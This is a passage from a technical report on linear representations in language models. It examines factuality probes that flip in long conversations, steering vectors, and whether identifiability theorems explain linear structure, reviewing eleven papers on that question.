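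In the first conversation, the user told the model that it was "opposite day", and the model gave wrong answers to two example questions. The scores then reversed, so non-factual answers scored as factual. The researchers suspected that their direction tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was factual, so they fitted a new direction that also had to identify factual answers in opposite-day conversations.

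The new direction failed in other conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model described the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. This happened whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had pasted in a script. When a script had two models argue about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that were clearly fiction had a much weaker effect.

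Gemma may still have a stable direction for factuality despite the flips. Let $t$ be $1$ for a factual answer and $-1$ for a non-factual one, and let $c$ be $1$ in a short text and $-1$ in a long conversation. Suppose the model's vector is $(t, 3ct)$. In short texts, the vectors are $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, so a probe trained on them with a penalty on large weights, like the one used here, has weights proportional to $(1,3)$. Its score is then $10t$ in short texts but $-8t$ in the conversation, so the sign reverses. A probe with the weights $(1,0)$ would have worked in both. Training on opposite-day examples removes one such dependence on context but may leave others.

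The results are consistent with a pattern in the data, where what speakers say next depends on what they have already said. Someone who has just claimed to be a god, for example, is unlikely to deny it in the next sentence. If truth becomes a direction because true statements cluster together, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, that direction should also depend on the surrounding text. The DeepMind researchers interpret the flips as role-play, which fits this explanation. They also found weaker flips in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion version. Larger models may fit this dependence on context more closely, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that. The study also covers only a few conversations and does not establish what causes the flips.

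### What a probe's success cannot show

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions. A vector represents features linearly if it is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. The features are linearly accessible if linear probes can recover those values. The onion example has linear representation without linear accessibility, because $h$ is a weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ but no linear probe can recover $x_2$.

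In the factuality example, by contrast, the probe $(1,0)$ always reads $t$ correctly, but the step from a non-factual to a factual answer is $(2,6)$ in short texts and $(2,-6)$ in the conversation. The cosine similarity of these steps is −0.8. A probe can therefore work in every context even when the steps aren't parallel, and a steering vector computed from short texts could have the wrong effect later in a conversation. The DeepMind researchers found that steering along one direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

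A probe can also classify accurately but match the model's probabilities poorly. Valer and colleagues compared their probe for tense in Llama with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that only finds a boundary between classes. The F1 scores were almost the same, 0.95 for the probe and 0.94 for the support vector machine, but the KL divergences were 0.02 and 0.76. The support vector machine's divergence was worse than the shuffled baseline's.

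A successful probe also doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, while guessing would give about 7 and 12. Interventions are better evidence of use, but their results may fit more than one description of the representation. In the largest recurrent networks, interventions based on subspaces worked every time, and those based on scale worked 94 percent of the time.

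Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. He computed each steering vector from examples with and without a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between these examples pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that the model represents the less steerable behaviours nonlinearly, but poor alignment could also arise because the paired examples differ in more than the behaviour. The choice of examples also affects the direction of the steering vector. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that their vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

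## How often is the gap between sharing and presence overlooked?

Nobody appears to have counted the papers that use a theorem about sharing to explain presence. Three arXiv searches for work on identifiability and linear representations turned up no such count, though none was aimed specifically at finding one. The closest thing is a table in the survey by Lee and colleagues, which sorts papers by how they use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". It lists four papers that support the hypothesis with theory and nearly 40 that assume it to justify a method such as probing or steering. None of its eight categories records whether a paper separates sharing from presence, and the survey cites neither Roeder and colleagues nor Marconato and colleagues.

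The survey does treat presence as unsolved. According to Lee and colleagues, nobody can yet explain why a feature is linear in some models, layers and texts but not in others. They mention two candidates, which are a speculation by Henighan and Olah that networks prefer information they can retrieve cheaply, and the correlation with how often facts appear in the training text. They also propose a definition. Let $h(x)$ be the vector for a text $x$ at a given layer of a given model, and let $y(x)$ be the true value of a feature. The model linearly represents the feature over a distribution of texts if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ with

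$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. They call this "representation formation", but it only tests whether a probe works on a finished model. It doesn't cover how training produced the vectors, and because it involves a single model, it can't express sharing either.

### Eleven papers

Without a count of how often the gap is overlooked, one can only read individual papers, and four were obvious choices. Marconato and colleagues proved the all-or-none theorem, Liu and colleagues explicitly use identifiability to explain linear representations, and Lee and colleagues survey the field. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that a low test loss can't explain some of the most interesting abilities of language models, because models with the same loss can differ in those abilities.

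The other seven came from the arXiv searches. They build on the theorems of Roeder or Marconato and their colleagues, or use the term "linear identifiability" in a related sense. This report has already discussed three of them, the experiments by Valer and colleagues and the 2025 and 2026 papers by Nielsen and colleagues. The remaining four are *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), *Exponential Family Attention* (2025), *Complete or Sparse* (2026) and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026).

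This sample can't establish how often the gap is overlooked, because searching for "identifiability" favours papers by researchers who think about it carefully, and Marconato co-wrote four of the eleven papers. A proper estimate would need a random sample of the papers that cite these theorems, with at least two people judging each one independently.

The claims in the first five rows of the table come from abstracts or introductions, and those in the other six come from the passages on identifiability. Each entry in the last column concerns the result or passage described in its row.

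| Paper | What it proves or does | What it claims | Does it state an assumption that yields presence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues | Some linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none | Identifiability is "a possible explanation for the ubiquity of linear properties" | No; it leaves the origins to future work |
| Liu and colleagues | Under several conditions, embeddings are roughly linear in the log-posteriors of concepts | "a unified and principled perspective for understanding the linear representation hypothesis" | Yes: hidden concepts generate the text |
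| Reizinger and colleagues | Models with nearly equal predictions can differ in in-context learning | Some good qualities "are not a consequence of good statistical generalization" | Yes, for abilities but not for linearity: inductive biases |
| Lee and colleagues | Surveys the literature | Claims are "only well-defined relative to a specific model", layer, feature and dataset | No; it calls the question open |
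| Valer and colleagues | Measures relational linearity in two models | "Linear properties are ubiquitous in the representations of language models" | It needs none, because it measures presence |
| Nielsen and colleagues, 2025 | A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar vectors | Identifiability concerns changes that "leave a model's output distribution unchanged" | No; the result is about sharing |
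| Nielsen and colleagues, 2026 | Close logits imply nearly linearly related vectors | Final-layer vectors are "the only representations we will consider" | No; the result is about sharing |
| *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* | Extends identifiability to earlier layers | Ideal training fixes final-layer vectors "up to some unknown linear transformation" | No; the result is about sharing |
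| *Exponential Family Attention* | Restates the definition of Roeder and colleagues | Equal distributions imply vectors that match up to "some invertible" matrices | No; the definition is about sharing |
| *Complete or Sparse* | A classifier with enough capacity recovers hidden variables up to a linear map | The answer "depends critically on the data generating process" | Yes: hidden variables generate the data |
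| *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* | Reviews identifiability as related work | Identifiability results "give formal conditions for recovering latents" | Only implicitly, in the word "latents" |

### Three relations called linear

None of the eleven papers plainly confuses linear equivalence between two models with linear geometry inside one. Marconato and colleagues warn against this mistake, writing that linear properties "are not to be confused with the linear equivalence class". *Exponential Family Attention* correctly defines linear identifiability as a relation between two parameter settings with the same distribution. It repeats a small error by Roeder and colleagues, who overlook that one can add a fixed vector to all the unembeddings, but this error has no bearing on presence.

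The vocabulary makes confusion easy, though, because *Complete or Sparse* uses "linearly identifiable" for another relation. It assumes that hidden variables $z$ generate the data through an unknown nonlinear function, and calls a system linearly identifiable if its encoder undoes that function up to a linear map. The two uses of the term correspond to

$$f(x)=M\tilde f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

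The left equation relates two models and doesn't imply that either has a direction for anything. The right equation relates a model to the variables behind its data. If one coordinate of $z$ is gender, changing it by $\delta$ moves every embedding by $\delta$ times the same column of $A$, so all gender steps are parallel as long as that column isn't zero.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* comes closest to confusing sharing with presence when it lists linear identifiability among the results that "give formal conditions for recovering latents". That is true of theorems that model how latent variables generate the data, but the theorem of Roeder and colleagues has no latent variables to recover. The sentence is background, and it groups linear identifiability with nonlinear independent component analysis, which aims to recover hidden sources. The same passage includes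 the caveat that separating the factors behind data is impossible "without inductive biases or supervision".

### Sharing as an explanation of ubiquity

In their abstract, Marconato and colleagues present identifiability as "a possible explanation for the ubiquity of linear properties across language models". Someone who reads only this sentence could easily take it as an explanation of presence, because "ubiquity" suggests that researchers keep finding these properties. Valer and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, use "ubiquitous" in that sense.

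The intended question is clearer in the introduction: "This ubiquity is puzzling, as different internal representations can produce identical next-token distributions". The theorem answers that puzzle for some properties without an extra premise, but explaining presence would also require a reason for the predictions to have the matching regularity.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* presents its claim as one about sharing from the start. It says that perfect optimisation on infinite data would yield the same final-layer vectors "every time", up to a linear map. Even this claim holds only if the model can express the distribution of the data and the data include every text. A text that never occurs has no effect on the loss, so its embedding isn't determined, however much data there is.

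The same paper extends identifiability to earlier layers, which the theorems of Roeder and Marconato and their colleagues don't cover. Its condition is that the later part of the network is locally bi-Lipschitz, which means that it neither stretches nor shrinks small distances by more than a limited factor. A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose that two networks have the same outputs, and that in both of them the later layers change all distances by a factor between $1/K$ and $K$. If $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the vectors at the earlier layer and $o$ is the common output, then

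$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le K\,\lVert o(x)-o(x')\rVert \le K^2\,\lVert\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')\rVert$$

With $K=1.1$, corresponding distances in the two networks differ by at most 21 percent. This would be a useful guarantee of similarity, but two networks could satisfy it without having any linear structure.

### When models with the same loss disagree

Reizinger and colleagues reason in the opposite direction. If two models have the same test loss and only one has some property, the loss can't explain why a trained model has it. This inference is sound, and their main experiment illustrates it well.

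They trained transformers on strings in which a run of a's precedes an equally long run of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an "a" never follows a "b". A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, and the loss does not depend on how a model completes it. After such prompts, the trained models still balanced the letters 43.7 percent of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas untrained models never did. Two further models, trained with an extra signal for or against balancing the letters, reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced them.

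Reizinger and colleagues' conclusion that language models "still extrapolate due to inductive biases" overstates the role of those biases if taken literally. The training data supply the rule that strings contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and nothing would lead a transformer trained on strings with twice as many b's as a's to balance them. The bias explains why the model extends the rule to strings it has never seen. Their more careful claim elsewhere, that the behaviour is "not merely a consequence of good generalisation", still holds.

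They also prove a similar result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For any positive $\varepsilon$, they construct a model that is within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from one that has the ability, but that gets the answer wrong. They swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers after a few long prompts, which are so rare that the swap barely affects the divergence. A change in one pair's log-odds after a single rare text can likewise destroy exact parallelism.

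Models that compute exactly the same function can also differ after further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment that placed a small transformer inside a larger one without changing its predictions. Training the larger network led to a different solution with the same loss, and accuracy after further training on new tasks differed by 10 percent.

The paper offers no explanation of linear structure. It mentions the subject only in a list of research questions, one of which is whether linearity could itself "explain OOD extrapolation" (extending rules to inputs unlike the training data).

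### From a few models to all

Valer and colleagues summarise their results by saying that "language models encode relational properties in a largely linear manner". They tested two models, and for one of them, Gemma 2, the probe for language did little better than a constant prediction. They also mention "model-dependent or weaker effects" for language and subjectivity in the same sentence, so "language models" is probably shorthand for the two they studied. The claim about tense in those two models needs no further premise.

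Lee and colleagues object to broader versions of this step, writing that results for one model "do not guarantee generalization" to a model with a different design or different training text. Marconato and colleagues likewise say that claims of ubiquity "cannot solely be based on observations of linearity in individual model instances". The all-or-none theorem does permit going from one model to others when the models make the same predictions and the property meets the theorem's conditions, but people usually leave out the premise that the predictions are the same.

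They can also leave out the layer. Rohweder and colleagues, who are not in the sample of eleven, did this when they applied the all-or-none theorem to measurements that start from an intermediate layer.

Even a probe that works in every model may have a dull explanation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* points out that with enough random features, "arbitrarily complex targets become linearly recoverable". Let $s$ be $1$ for male and $-1$ for female, and let $c$ be $1$ for royal and $-1$ for common. The product $sc$ is the contrived concept that groups male royals with female commoners, and no linear probe can read it from $s$ and $c$ alone. But for all four combinations,

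$$sc = 2\max(0,\,s+c)-s-c-1$$

One untrained ReLU unit that computes $\max(0,s+c)$ therefore makes the contrived concept linearly readable, even though the concept plays no part in language. The paper suggests a stricter test, in which a representation that really encodes a factor should work beyond the range of the training examples. The formula fails this test because for $s=2$ and $c=-2$ it gives $-1$, while the product is $-4$.

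### What the assumed concepts supply

The clearest case of misplaced credit in the sample is Liu and colleagues' attempt to explain the linear representation hypothesis "through the lens of identifiability". Their theorem yields linear structure if its approximations hold, but that structure also depends on an assumed model in which hidden concepts generate the text.

An identifiability theorem can produce presence if one treats the source of the text as one of the models to compare. Suppose that the source itself chooses words by a softmax,

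$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(z(x)\cdot g^*(y)\big)$$

where the coordinates of $z(x)$ are concepts such as gender and formality. If a trained model has the same dimension and reproduces this distribution, and the diversity condition holds, then the linear identifiability theorem gives $f(x)=Mz(x)$. Every gender step in the trained model is now parallel to the first column of $M$. The argument is valid, but all the theorem does is carry linearity over from the source to the model. The assumption about the source put it there.

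A different source would have given a different geometry. If $t$ is the time of year and the source scores words by $(\cos t,\sin t)$, the same theorem gives $f(x)=M(\cos t,\sin t)^\top$. The embeddings then lie on an ellipse, and the direction of a one-month step depends on the time of year.

Liu and colleagues use a less restrictive source, but they misattribute the result in a similar way. They trace all the forms of the hypothesis to the matrix $A=L^{-\top}D$ and write that it, "in essence, arises from the data diversity condition". That condition only ensures that $L$, the matrix of the model's unembedding differences, has an inverse. The information about concepts is in $D$, which records how the probabilities of the concepts vary with the next token. If tokens carried no information about the concepts, $D$ and therefore $A$ would be zero. The unembedding differences could still be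 linearly independent, so the diversity condition could hold even if no concept had a direction.

Liu and colleagues state the premise openly, however. They introduce the concept model before the theorem in their abstract, and later write, in a passage on sparse autoencoders, that "the identifiability result depends on the proposed latent variable model". In research on hidden causes, "identifiability" often refers to both a data model and the proof that one can recover its variables, and in that sense their phrase about the lens of identifiability is reasonable. Their theorem shows that if concepts generate text as they assume, and the remainder is small, then embeddings are close to linear in the log-posteriors. They go further in the abstract, where they write that the theorem "provides evidence that LLMs capture essential underlying generative factors". Because the theorem assumes such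 factors, it can't be evidence that real text has them, although their experiments might be.

*Complete or Sparse* is more careful about this. It says that whether a network recovers hidden variables up to a linear map "depends critically on the data generating process and the capacity of the neural representation". Because it includes the missing premise with the claim, the claim holds as written.

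Linear structure can also be credited to the loss function instead of to identifiability. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes the theory of Jiang and colleagues as showing that "softmax and cross-entropy promote a linear structure". Softmax and cross-entropy matter, but the theory also assumes that texts and tokens share two-valued hidden concepts. A model trained with the same softmax and loss on text from the circular source would learn an ellipse. The survey later makes the weaker, correct claim that softmax and cross-entropy "can promote" linear structure.

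Lee and colleagues do notice the premise in another case. They object that *Cross-entropy is all you need to invert the data generating process*, a 2025 paper by Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, relies on assumptions about how the latent features are distributed that are "difficult to justify". A more generous reading of the title is that cross-entropy is the only training objective needed when the data meet those assumptions.
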